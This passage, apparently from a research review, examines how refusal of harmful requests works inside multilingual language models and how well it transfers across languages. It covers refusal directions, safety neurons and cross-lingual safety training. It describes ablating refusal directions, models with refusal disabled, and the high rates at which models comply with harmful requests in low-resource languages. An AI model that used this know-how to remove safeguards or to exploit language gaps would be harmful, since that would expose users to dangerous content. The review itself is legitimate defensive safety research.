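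When an intervention weakens refusal, compliance rises and the ceiling becomes the problem. The English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7 points, from 92.0% to 99.1%, because there was little room left. Conversely, compliance in Bashkir stood at 88.6% after Ivanova used the Tajik direction. On its own, this figure suggests that the direction had disabled refusal, but the rate had been 87.9% to begin with. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the room that remained, where *c* is the compliance rate:

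$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that it refused more than before. Her compliance rates give these results:

| Source of the direction | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
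| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The correction makes results near the ceiling less precise because it divides by a small number. The model initially refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful requests in Tajik, so each of these requests changes the Tajik value by about 0.02. The −1.30 for Bashkir means that compliance fell from 88% to 72%, which is more than the 12 points between the starting rate and 100%. The value of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence interval for compliance, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the starting rate.

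### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions were unreliable

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work as refusal directions in any of the languages. The ceiling can't be the whole reason, because the English direction had a clear effect in both Bashkir and Tajik under the same conditions.

A more likely reason is the way researchers compute the directions. The difference between the two averages captures refusal only if the model reacts differently to harmful and harmless requests. The model refused only 8% of the harmful requests in Tajik and 12% in Bashkir, so the harmful average included few refusals. The difference may instead reflect the topics and wording of the two sets, or errors in the machine translation. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

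The choice of layer may also matter. The English and Belarusian directions came from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal did so around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore hold some information relevant to refusal in these languages at other layers, which a comparison at layer 30 would miss.

Ivanova's conclusion is somewhat too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% and in English from 4.9% to 33.2%, both far beyond the margin of error. This direction may contain part of the shared refusal direction mixed with unrelated differences. That would explain why it had an effect in languages where the model still refused often and none in Tajik itself, but her experiments don't test this. They also cover only one model.

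The results still narrow the universality claim. A direction from a language in which the model refuses reliably can affect refusal in many others, including some in which it seldom refuses. The reverse doesn't hold, so the English direction can affect refusal in a language that yields no usable direction of its own.

### More than one direction can work

A direction that works in two languages may not be the only one that represents refusal in either. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in two small models. For harmful requests, one direction was enough and adding more helped little, but different ways of computing it produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. When the models were instructed to decline everything, even five directions together could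 not reliably control their refusals of harmless requests.

Refusal directions also vary with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from sets of prompts that a model might decline for different reasons, such as hate speech, missing information or a request beyond its abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, by a similar amount whichever direction was used. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

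These findings make comparisons between languages harder to interpret. If two directions with a cosine of 0.5 can have nearly the same effect within one model, a similar cosine between two languages' refusal directions doesn't show that refusal will fail to transfer. Refusal might also transfer between languages that represent it differently, because several directions may lead to the same behaviour. Given Joad and colleagues' finding about harmless requests, some of the refusals that the English direction restored in Bashkir and Tajik may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

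The amount of training in a language may affect how parallel the directions are. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India. In a middle layer, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had an average cosine of 0.90 between English and five Indian languages, including Punjabi and Malayalam, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The directions were nearly parallel, but the difference was longer in English (37.4, compared with 22 to 25), so the model marked harm more strongly in English.

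Sarvam-30B also relied on English internally. In the reasoning it wrote before answering requests in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters came from the basic Latin set. The logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's latent language plays a part in how it handles harmful requests.

Kompella and Mahajan computed a second direction from the difference between the model's states when it refused and when it complied. The two directions were almost at right angles, and their cosine, averaged across languages, was at most 0.10 at any layer. In this model, then, the direction that languages share mainly marks a request as harmful, and a separate change in later layers produces the refusal.

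## Why does understanding a harmful request not ensure refusal?

Before a model can refuse to help sell stolen goods, it has to represent what the request means and register that the request is harmful. It then has to turn this information into a refusal. Comprehension, harm detection and refusal can each fail, and the failures look different from inside the model:

| Step that fails | Typical reply | Internal states |
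|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Off topic, garbled or in the wrong language | The meaning is missing or distorted |
| Harm detection | A usable harmful answer | Harmful and harmless requests look alike |
| Refusal | A usable harmful answer | Harmful and harmless requests differ, but the difference has too little effect |

The reply alone doesn't show whether a model failed to detect harm or detected it and failed to refuse. Misunderstanding a request can even make a model look safer, because a garbled answer does little harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answer using retrieved web pages. In lower-resource languages, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had harm rates of 67.9% to 71.0% on requests they understood, and 53.7% to 63.8% on requests they didn't. The study measured comprehension separately from the replies,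 so this is only an association. Still, it suggests that better comprehension alone won't make a model refuse more.

### The retained component in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, from August 2026, looks for the point of failure in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its researchers used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then adapted them to local usage and culture. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, contains both the literal and adapted versions, some of which differ by a single word. In a Swahili request about a fake bank account, for example, the literal version uses "bandia" for "fake", and the adapted one uses "feki", a loanword from English.

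The researchers ran the prompts through Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the internal state at the last token in layer 16. In each language, they subtracted the average state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. The retained component is the share of the English difference that reappears in the other language ℓ:

$$R=\frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}\times 100\%$$

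For the literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the numerator was 4.7303 and the denominator 17.3232, which gives 27.3%. A value of 100% would mean harmful and safe prompts lie as far apart along the English direction in Swahili as they do in English. A negative value means the difference points the opposite way.

The measure combines angle and length. The cosine between the Swahili and English differences was 0.46, and the Swahili difference was about 59% as long, so the retained component is 0.46 × 0.59, or 0.27. The values for the literal prompts were:

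| Language | Script | Mistral | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Amharic | Ge'ez | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |

Eleven of the 12 combinations retained less than 10%. The adapted prompts gave similar results, with 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and at most 6.6% elsewhere. Three of the four languages use Latin script, so an unfamiliar alphabet can't explain the low values. In Mistral, Amharic, the only one not written in Latin script, retained more than Hausa and Swahili did.

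The researchers also calculated how likely each model was to produce one of several standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. They conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to the mechanism that produces refusal.

The refusal figures support this link between geometry and behaviour less well than they seem to. Averaged over the models, the refusal probability for literal prompts was highest in Hausa, at 3.57%, although Hausa retained almost none of the English difference. The refusal probability in Swahili was only 0.22%.

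A fixed list of phrases can also miss refusals that are worded differently. When Llama received the Swahili request about a fake bank account, it replied that it couldn't open bank accounts or carry out financial transactions. A native speaker judged that this reply showed concern for safety, but it doesn't begin with "Samahani". Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whole replies and found that the same Llama model refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili requests. They used different requests, and their judge tended to overcount refusals, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

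### Did the models understand the requests?

The main evidence that the models understood the requests is the similarity between their internal states for the literal and adapted versions. The differences between harmful and safe prompts were nearly parallel for the two versions, with a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996. But the versions often share most of their words, so a model could give them similar states without understanding either, perhaps recognising little more than that each is a question in Twi.

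The calculation also tends to give high values, because both differences subtract the same safe average. Suppose this average is (0, 0), the literal average is (10, 1) and the adapted average is (10, −1). The cosine between the differences is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the second number has opposite signs in the two versions. If that number encoded the meaning of the request, the cosine would be high despite the disagreement in meaning.

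The safe prompts came from sources other than Do-Not-Answer, and those sources varied by language. The Twi prompts came from a collection of English sentences with Twi translations, and the Hausa and Swahili prompts came from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. English and Amharic had their own sources. The difference between harmful and safe prompts in each language may therefore reflect topic and style as well as harm, and the mix of these varies by language. This could lower the retained component even if a model represents harm the same way in each language.

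Judging by their replies, the models often failed to understand the requests. Qwen answered a Twi request for an offensive joke in French and guessed that the language was Wolof. Mistral answered an Amharic request with strings that aren't Amharic words. The researchers acknowledge that Amharic text breaks into many small tokens, which probably distorts the internal states before any safety mechanism acts.

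Their main example of comprehension without refusal, Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for a buyer of stolen goods, is also doubtful. The main text describes the reply as coherent and says that the model clearly understood the request. But the comment printed with the example says that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only limited understanding of the adapted one.

Llama in Swahili is the only combination of model and language with a substantial retained component, and a native speaker judged that Llama had understood both versions of the bank account request. The English signal may therefore be missing in the other combinations partly because the models understand too little.

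The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a follow-up. They also had no control language in which the models refuse reliably, and say that no African language meets this condition at this model size. A language from elsewhere could serve, such as Arabic, in which Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 6.1% of harmful requests in tests by Wang and colleagues. Calculating the retained component for Arabic, with safe prompts from a separate dataset, would show whether the measure is high where refusal works. Without such a comparison, it is hard to judge whether 27% is high or low.

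### How far do the results conflict with a universal direction?

The African-language results seem to contradict the finding that refusal directions work across languages, but the two studies measured different things:

| | Study of 14 languages | Study of four African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Yoruba | All four |
| Layer | The most effective one in each model | 16 in every model |
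| Safe prompts | Translations of the same English prompts | Different sources, depending on the language |
| Harmful prompts the model was inclined to answer | Left out | Included |
| Main evidence | Refusal before and after an intervention | Angles and lengths of internal differences |

The choice of layer explains little of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues found that languages were most similar near layer 12 in Llama and around layers 15 to 19 in Qwen. Layer 16 is therefore a reasonable choice for Qwen and a less suitable one for Llama. However, the retained component was below 10% in every language in Qwen, and Llama had the highest value.

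The choice of languages matters more. The universality claim covers only languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and these models seldom refuse in the four African languages. Wang and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to languages with very little data. The new results therefore conflict with a broader claim that all languages share one refusal direction, which Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik had already contradicted.

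A low retained component also doesn't mean the English direction has no effect. Adding it restored many refusals in Bashkir, although the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it. A similar intervention could work in Twi or Hausa, even though the retained component there is close to zero.

### Harm that a model registers but doesn't refuse

Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence that models can detect a harmful request without refusing it. They also tested Swahili and Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but used translations of the same safe and harmful prompts in every language. For each model, they used the direction from the layer where removing it reduced refusal most, which was layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen.

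In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so a refusal did not indicate that a request was harmful. Its internal states still separated harmful and harmless requests well above chance. Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the models' internal states, using mainly data from high-resource languages, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier flagged a request as harmful, they added the harm direction to the model's activations. Across six low-resource languages and three models, this raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 67.2%.

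The models still answered many harmful requests, probably for reasons that differed by model. The classifier had flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen did not refuse, compared with 50% for Llama and only 6% for Gemma. For Qwen in Amharic, it flagged 83.6% of all harmful requests, but more than half of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused. A better classifier would help most with Gemma, whereas Qwen also needs a more effective way to refuse flagged requests.

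Local references to harm don't necessarily prevent a classifier from detecting it. The researchers tested the method on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The classifier missed only 2.4% to 3.3% of 1,316 requests about sensitive regional topics. But even after the intervention, Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% of the requests it should have refused, although the classifier had flagged them. The figure was 49.8% for Llama and 8.2% for Gemma.

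These results show that the internal states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different English datasets, so a classifier could rely partly on differences in topic or wording. The interventions make this less of a concern, since removing the direction reduced refusal in high-resource languages and adding it often restored refusal in low-resource ones.

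### Detection and refusal in Sarvam-30B

In their study of Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan controlled for topic more closely by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. They translated 100 pairs from English into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Most of the layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them.

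A classifier could identify the language of a prompt from the internal states 99.6% of the time in layer 1, but only 40% in layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. By layer 18, accuracy was back at 96%. The languages' harm directions were also nearly parallel in layer 11. The separate change that produces refusal came later, as the difference between the states of refused and answered requests grew from a length of 13.7 in layer 11 to 81.7 in layer 18.

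To test whether the harm direction causes refusal, the researchers added it in layer 10. When they did this for a single step, refusal words became more probable in that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it for every token the model wrote, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in the Indian languages. It also refused 4% of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same strength made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests.

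This suggests that refusal develops while the model writes its reasoning and answer. The intervention was also less effective in later layers. In a separate test, it restored 80% to 93% of refusals when applied in layer 5, 8 or 10, but only 29% in layer 14.

Kompella and Mahajan's results suggest that a model may register harm but not strongly enough to refuse. The harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages than in English, and a classifier was about 7 percentage points less accurate at detecting it. Strengthening the signal also restored many refusals, as would be expected if it had been too weak. The low scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages also suggest this explanation. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their results support a more cautious conclusion.

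Sarvam-30B's later layers may add to the problem. For each language and layer, the researchers identified the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to whether a request was harmful. The overlap between English and the Indian languages, measured by Jaccard similarity, fell from 0.43 in layer 11 (about six shared experts out of ten) to 0.03 in layer 18 (roughly what chance would produce).

The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The researchers describe the falling overlap as a possible cause of the safety gap, but they did not test whether making the later experts more alike would restore refusal.

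One late intervention restored some refusals in Sarvam-30B. In layer 18, the attention component pushed against refusal while the experts pushed towards it. Halving the attention component's output restored refusal in 54% of the harmful cases, with little loss of fluency. Doubling the experts' output damaged the text much more. A model can therefore fail to refuse partly because one component suppresses a refusal that another is producing.

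### Safety neurons in different languages

Overlap between languages can also be measured in individual neurons, the smallest units within a layer. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, define safety neurons as those whose activity differs strongly and consistently between harmful and harmless requests. They identified these neurons separately in each language and compared the sets using Jaccard similarity. High-resource languages shared more safety neurons with one another than low-resource languages shared with them or among themselves.

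When the researchers increased the activity of the English safety neurons, harmful replies became less common in several other languages, though by varying amounts. They attribute this variation to differences in how much each language's safety neurons overlap with the English ones. If harmful requests in a language activate other neurons, strengthening the English ones may do little. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that translated requests do activate safety neurons first identified in English, but it counts Chinese and Korean among the languages that are not high-resource.

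Low overlap could arise even if low-resource languages don't each have their own safety mechanism. If a model reacts only weakly to harm in Bengali, random variation will affect the choice of neurons more. The selected neurons would then overlap little with those selected in any other language, as Liang and colleagues found. Researchers could check this by splitting the Bengali prompts in half and selecting neurons from each half. If the two sets also differed widely, researchers could infer little from the low overlap with English about whether the languages share a mechanism.

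## Does safety training in one language carry over to others?

Researchers have also tested directly whether safety training in one language improves safety in another, because the overlap between languages inside finished models doesn't show whether it would.

### An early success with toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts. Each prompt came with a toxic and a harmless continuation, and the training taught the models to prefer the harmless one. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. For a prompt *x* with a preferred text *y₊* and a rejected text *y₋*, it minimises

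$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *π* is the probability the model gives a text, *π₀* is the frozen copy's probability, *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred text over the rejected one more strongly than the copy did. All the training texts were English, so any change in other languages must come from something the model shares between languages.

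The researchers then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. All six models also wrote somewhat less fluently afterwards, as measured by how well another model could predict their text.

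Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 neurons, out of 196,608, which they identified using only English data. These neurons respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words. When one is active, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes certain words more likely. One of them promotes "corrupt" and "propaganda" in English, the first letters of the Russian word for propaganda, and the German "Politiker" (politician). Turning the 36 neurons down reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO also made these neurons less active in every language.

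The benefit still varied by language. For 200 toxic prompts, the researchers checked whether the internal state of a translation lay closest to that of its English original. The more often this sentence retrieval succeeded in a language, the more its toxicity fell, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data, improved least. Czech uses Latin script and is related to English, so in this case the amount of data may have mattered more than script or relatedness.

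Refusal may be harder to transfer than reduced toxicity. A model can make a 20-token continuation less toxic by avoiding certain words, but to refuse a request it must recognise what the request is for and write a different kind of reply. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, which found only limited transfer for refusing malicious instructions. None of their 17 languages is low-resource, because their toxicity-scoring tool doesn't cover such languages.

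### Retraining refusal in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to train refusal itself. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violations of privacy. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each of the 12 languages, some in a style such as slang or role play. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a copy of it with refusal disabled wrote the harmful replies. The researchers kept 1,400 requests per language for testing.

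Starting from the two copies of Llama with disabled refusal, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, they retrained each on English alone, on six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), on every language except English, or on all 12 in equal amounts. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table shows the average share of test requests that received a harmful reply:

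| Training data | Examples | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 67.17% | 68.69% | 59.77% | 58.99% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17% | 9.06% | 1.76% | 3.29% |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.56% | 3.85% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17% | 2.86% | 1.36% | 2.89% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 0.17% | 0.77% | 1.06% | 5.98% |
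| Original Llama, for comparison | – | 1.61% | 4.42% | 2.02% | 18.49% |

In the 70B model, safety training in English removed 98% of the harmful replies in high-resource languages and 87% in low-resource ones. Much of the effect therefore carried over, but the rate of harmful replies in low-resource languages was still almost 12 times as high as after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't reliably transfer from English. That is fair if a developer needs low rates in every language, but it would be misleading if taken to mean that no transfer happens.

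Rates also varied widely among the languages in the low-resource average. After safety training in English, the 70B model gave harmful replies to 2.12% of requests in Polish, 3.19% in Czech, 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. Czech and Slovak are very closely related, so distance from English can't explain why the Slovak rate was about four times the Czech rate.

Balanced training used 12 times as many examples as English training, so its advantage could come from the number of examples as well as the number of languages. The number of examples doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the high-resource set had six times as many examples as the English set, yet the low-resource rate only fell from 9.06% to 5.18%. A better test would divide the same 2,889 examples among all 12 languages, about 240 in each, and compare the result with English training.

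Individual rates are also worth treating with some caution. When the 70B model was trained on every language except English, it gave harmful replies to 8.25% of the Polish requests, even though the training data included Polish. After training on English alone, the rate was 2.12%. Nothing in the design explains this difference, so it may be chance variation between training runs.

### Why the smaller model looks different

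Balanced training was the worst of the four options for the 8B model according to the published rates, with an average of 3.52% across all languages, compared with 2.52% for English training. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as the best option for both models. Taken at face value, the rates mean that English refusals transfer better than refusals in the target languages.

A more likely explanation is that the 8B model may have learned to switch to English and refuse. Before retraining, it replied in the language of the request for 84.4% of low-resource requests, compared with 47.3% after English training and 70.3% after balanced training. The 70B model stayed in the right language for 99.9% of these requests after English training. The judges count a refusal in English as safe, although it may be of little use to someone who doesn't read English.

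Some results from training on a single language fit this explanation. After training in French, the 8B model answered only 3.4% of the Slovenian requests in Slovenian and gave harmful replies to 1.38% of all the Slovenian requests. After training in Italian, it answered 78.6% of the Slovak requests in Slovak and gave harmful replies to 25.32% of all the Slovak requests. But switching languages doesn't always make the model safe. After training in Lithuanian, it answered only 5.4% of the Polish requests in Polish, yet gave harmful replies to 20.32% of all the Polish requests. Separate harmful rates for replies in the right and the wrong language would show how much of the apparent transfer comes from switching.

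Switching may also occur in finished models. The safest model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, gave harmful replies to fewer than 2% of requests in every language. It almost always used the same short English refusal.

English training may also have made the 8B model worse at writing in low-resource languages. Its average correctness score on simple harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, fell from 2.05 to 1.14 out of 5 after the training. The starting score is uncertain because the paper lists the same values for correctness and fluency, possibly by mistake. The model did as well as before on multiple-choice questions, so it had probably not lost its understanding of these languages. Translating the low-resource tasks into English and the answers back gave better results than having the 8B model work in the original language.

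### Do related languages help each other?

The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of examples (2,889) each time. Training in English worked best. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the model gave harmful replies to 2.5% of the requests after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. The rate of harmful replies was 6.16% in Latvian after training in English, and 35.00% in English after training in Latvian.

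Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but their Czech results don't support this. After training in Polish, 5.60% of the model's replies in Czech were harmful, compared with 1.85% after training in French, 2.41% after English and 2.61% after German. The model even did better in Polish after training in any of those three languages than after training in Polish.

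These comparisons could hide a benefit of relatedness, because some languages are better sources than others for every target, and some targets are easier. One can estimate the rate to expect for a pair if relatedness made no difference:

$$\text{expected}=\text{average for the source}+\text{average for the target}-\text{overall average}$$

For Portuguese as the source and Spanish as the target, this gives 11.5 + 7.8 − 9.7 = 9.6%. The actual rate was 2.1%, so transfer was much better than expected. The same calculation gives these results for other related pairs:

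| Trained in | Tested in | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Spanish | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Spanish | Portuguese | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Polish | Czech | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Czech | Polish | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Lithuanian | Latvian | 22.2% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | Lithuanian | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Italian | Spanish | 8.9% | 12.4% |

Relatedness seems to help in most of these pairs, though not from Polish to Czech or from Italian to Spanish. The results for Spanish and Portuguese are the most convincing, because the model replied in the right language at least 94% of the time in both directions. After training in Czech, it answered only 23.5% of the Polish requests in Polish, so language switching may explain the Czech-to-Polish result. Even where relatedness helped, choosing a good source language mattered more. For example, training in English left only 0.43% harmful replies in Spanish, fewer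 than training in Portuguese did.

English may be such a good source because these models are most proficient in it. The quality of the examples is a less likely explanation. A reviewer checked 100 examples per language and judged the rejected replies dangerous in 93 of the English examples, but in only 63 each of the French and Latvian ones. Despite having the same count, French was the second-best source and Latvian the worst.

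### Restoring old behaviour or teaching new behaviour

Both models could originally refuse harmful requests, and the usual way of disabling refusal removes only the refusal direction. Much of their internal representation of harmful requests may therefore remain, and retraining in English could reconnect it to refusal in many languages at once.

In the 70B model, English training left a harmful rate of 9.06% in low-resource languages, about twice the original Llama model's 4.42%, while balanced training brought the rate down to 0.77%. English examples alone therefore restored only part of the earlier behaviour, and adding examples in the other languages lowered the harmful rate below its original level. Part of that gain may come from practice on similar requests, since the same process produced the training and test requests.

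English training reduced the 8B model's low-resource rate to 3.29%, far below the original 18.49%. The model may have learned something new, but if it often refused by switching to English, it didn't necessarily learn to refuse in the low-resource languages.

Li and colleagues found that training mGPT and BLOOM on English examples made them less toxic in other languages. Neither model had been trained to avoid toxic text before, which is evidence that transfer doesn't depend on earlier safety training. A similar experiment on refusal would start from a model that had never had safety training, teach it to refuse in English only, and then test it in other languages.

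### Training on the layer where meaning dominates

Other researchers have tried to improve transfer by aiming the training at internal states that languages share. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, start by looking for the layer where meaning dominates most over language. They feed a model the same requests in several languages and compute two silhouette scores at each layer *l*. One score shows how well the internal states group by request, and the other how well they group by language. The method chooses the layer with the largest difference:

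$$L=\arg\max_l\left[S_{\text{request}}(l)-S_{\text{language}}(l)\right]$$

This layer is 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then train a small network on the states at that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When the network flags a request, the system inserts a short instruction to refuse in the user's language. Finally, they train the model itself to act on this signal.

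All the safety training used English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers tested the result in these and seven other languages and compared it with six standard training methods that used the same three languages. One of these is ORPO, which also learns from preferred and rejected replies but doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The table shows the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-7B on translated requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, in five languages that were not part of the training:

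| Language | Before training | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 17% | 0% | 4% |
| Arabic | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| Javanese | 26% | 1% | 6% |
| Bengali | 52% | 14% | 16% |
| Swahili | 86% | 56% | 25% |

LASA had the lowest average on this test, 5.6% compared with 7.5% for ORPO, but only because of Swahili. ORPO did slightly better in the other four languages. Ordinary safety training in three languages can evidently carry over well to Thai, Arabic and Javanese, none of which is closely related to the training languages. It failed in Swahili, where LASA made a large difference.

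The Swahili figures are also the least certain. GPT-4o judged the replies, and Yang and colleagues checked only about 20 per language by hand. In that sample, GPT-4o judged 80% of the Swahili replies correctly, compared with at least 95% in every other language. Still, LASA also had the lowest Swahili rate in Llama and on a second set of requests, so judging errors probably don't explain the whole difference.

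The choice of layer seems to matter. Placing the small network at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average harmful rate of 8.0% over both tests, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer. This fits the evidence that middle layers represent meaning in a way that languages share. LASA was less effective when the meaning was indirect. In a test with requests written partly in emoji, it gave harmful replies to 3% of requests when the emoji closely matched the original wording and to 11% when they matched it loosely. ORPO's rate for the loose matches was 4%.

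LASA needs no safety data in the target language, but the model has to understand the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the small network recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately when the model scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili. The gain levelled off once a model was proficient in Swahili. Yang and colleagues' curve fits this pattern almost perfectly (*R²* = 0.988), but it has three adjustable parameters and is based on only a handful of models.

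### Training only the shared safety neurons

*Who Transfers Safety?* trains only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the model's parameters. The training data is 802 harmful English requests paired with refusals, plus translations of these into the target languages. The aim is to make requests in other languages activate more of these neurons.

To see which part of the method matters, *Who Transfers Safety?* compares it with training on English data alone and with training the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These are the average harmful rates on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages:

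| Model | Before training | English data only | Random neurons, all data | Safety neurons, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 23.49% | 5.12% | 1.59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.86% | 21.72% | 19.46% | 8.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47% | 10.98% | 13.06% | 2.22% |

The full method worked best in every model, so both the choice of neurons and the translated data seem to help. English data alone cut Llama's rate by about two thirds but more than doubled Gemma's. The study suggests that the model can't reliably apply what it learns from English data to other languages, but this doesn't explain why Gemma became less safe.

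To test what the translations contribute, the researchers left one language out of Llama's training and then tested the model in that language. Before training, the harmful rates in Bengali on the two tests were between 65% and 73% (the paper is inconsistent about which starting rate belongs to which test). Training without Bengali data reduced them to 12.8% and 15.2%, and training with it reduced them to 0.6% and 6.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require Bengali data, though adding it reduced the rates further.

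Training all the parameters on the same data made Llama almost as safe, with a rate of 3.76% on MultiJail. The main advantage of training few neurons may be that it damages other abilities less. Gemma's average score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 79.0% to 12.9% after full training, but was 79.4% when the researchers trained only the safety neurons. However, such a large drop could also mean that the settings for full training were poor.

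### From neurons to pathways

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that single neurons are too small a unit to study, because refusal depends on how signals pass from one layer to the next. They look for pairs of safety neurons in neighbouring layers where both tend to be active together on harmful requests, or where changing the first neuron changes the second. These connections form a language's safety pathways, and the ones it has in common with English are its shared pathways.

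To test whether the shared pathways affect refusal, the researchers replaced the activity of the neurons in those pathways with its average on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the rate of harmful replies in languages other than English from 32.5% to 91.7% on a set of translated harmful requests. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways left the rate at 32.3%. This is good evidence that the shared pathways help produce refusal.

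Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways, which include the shared ones, raised the rate of harmful replies only to 82.7%. Disabling them all may have damaged the text so much that some replies were unusable. If so, the increase in harmful replies doesn't precisely measure how much each set of pathways contributes.

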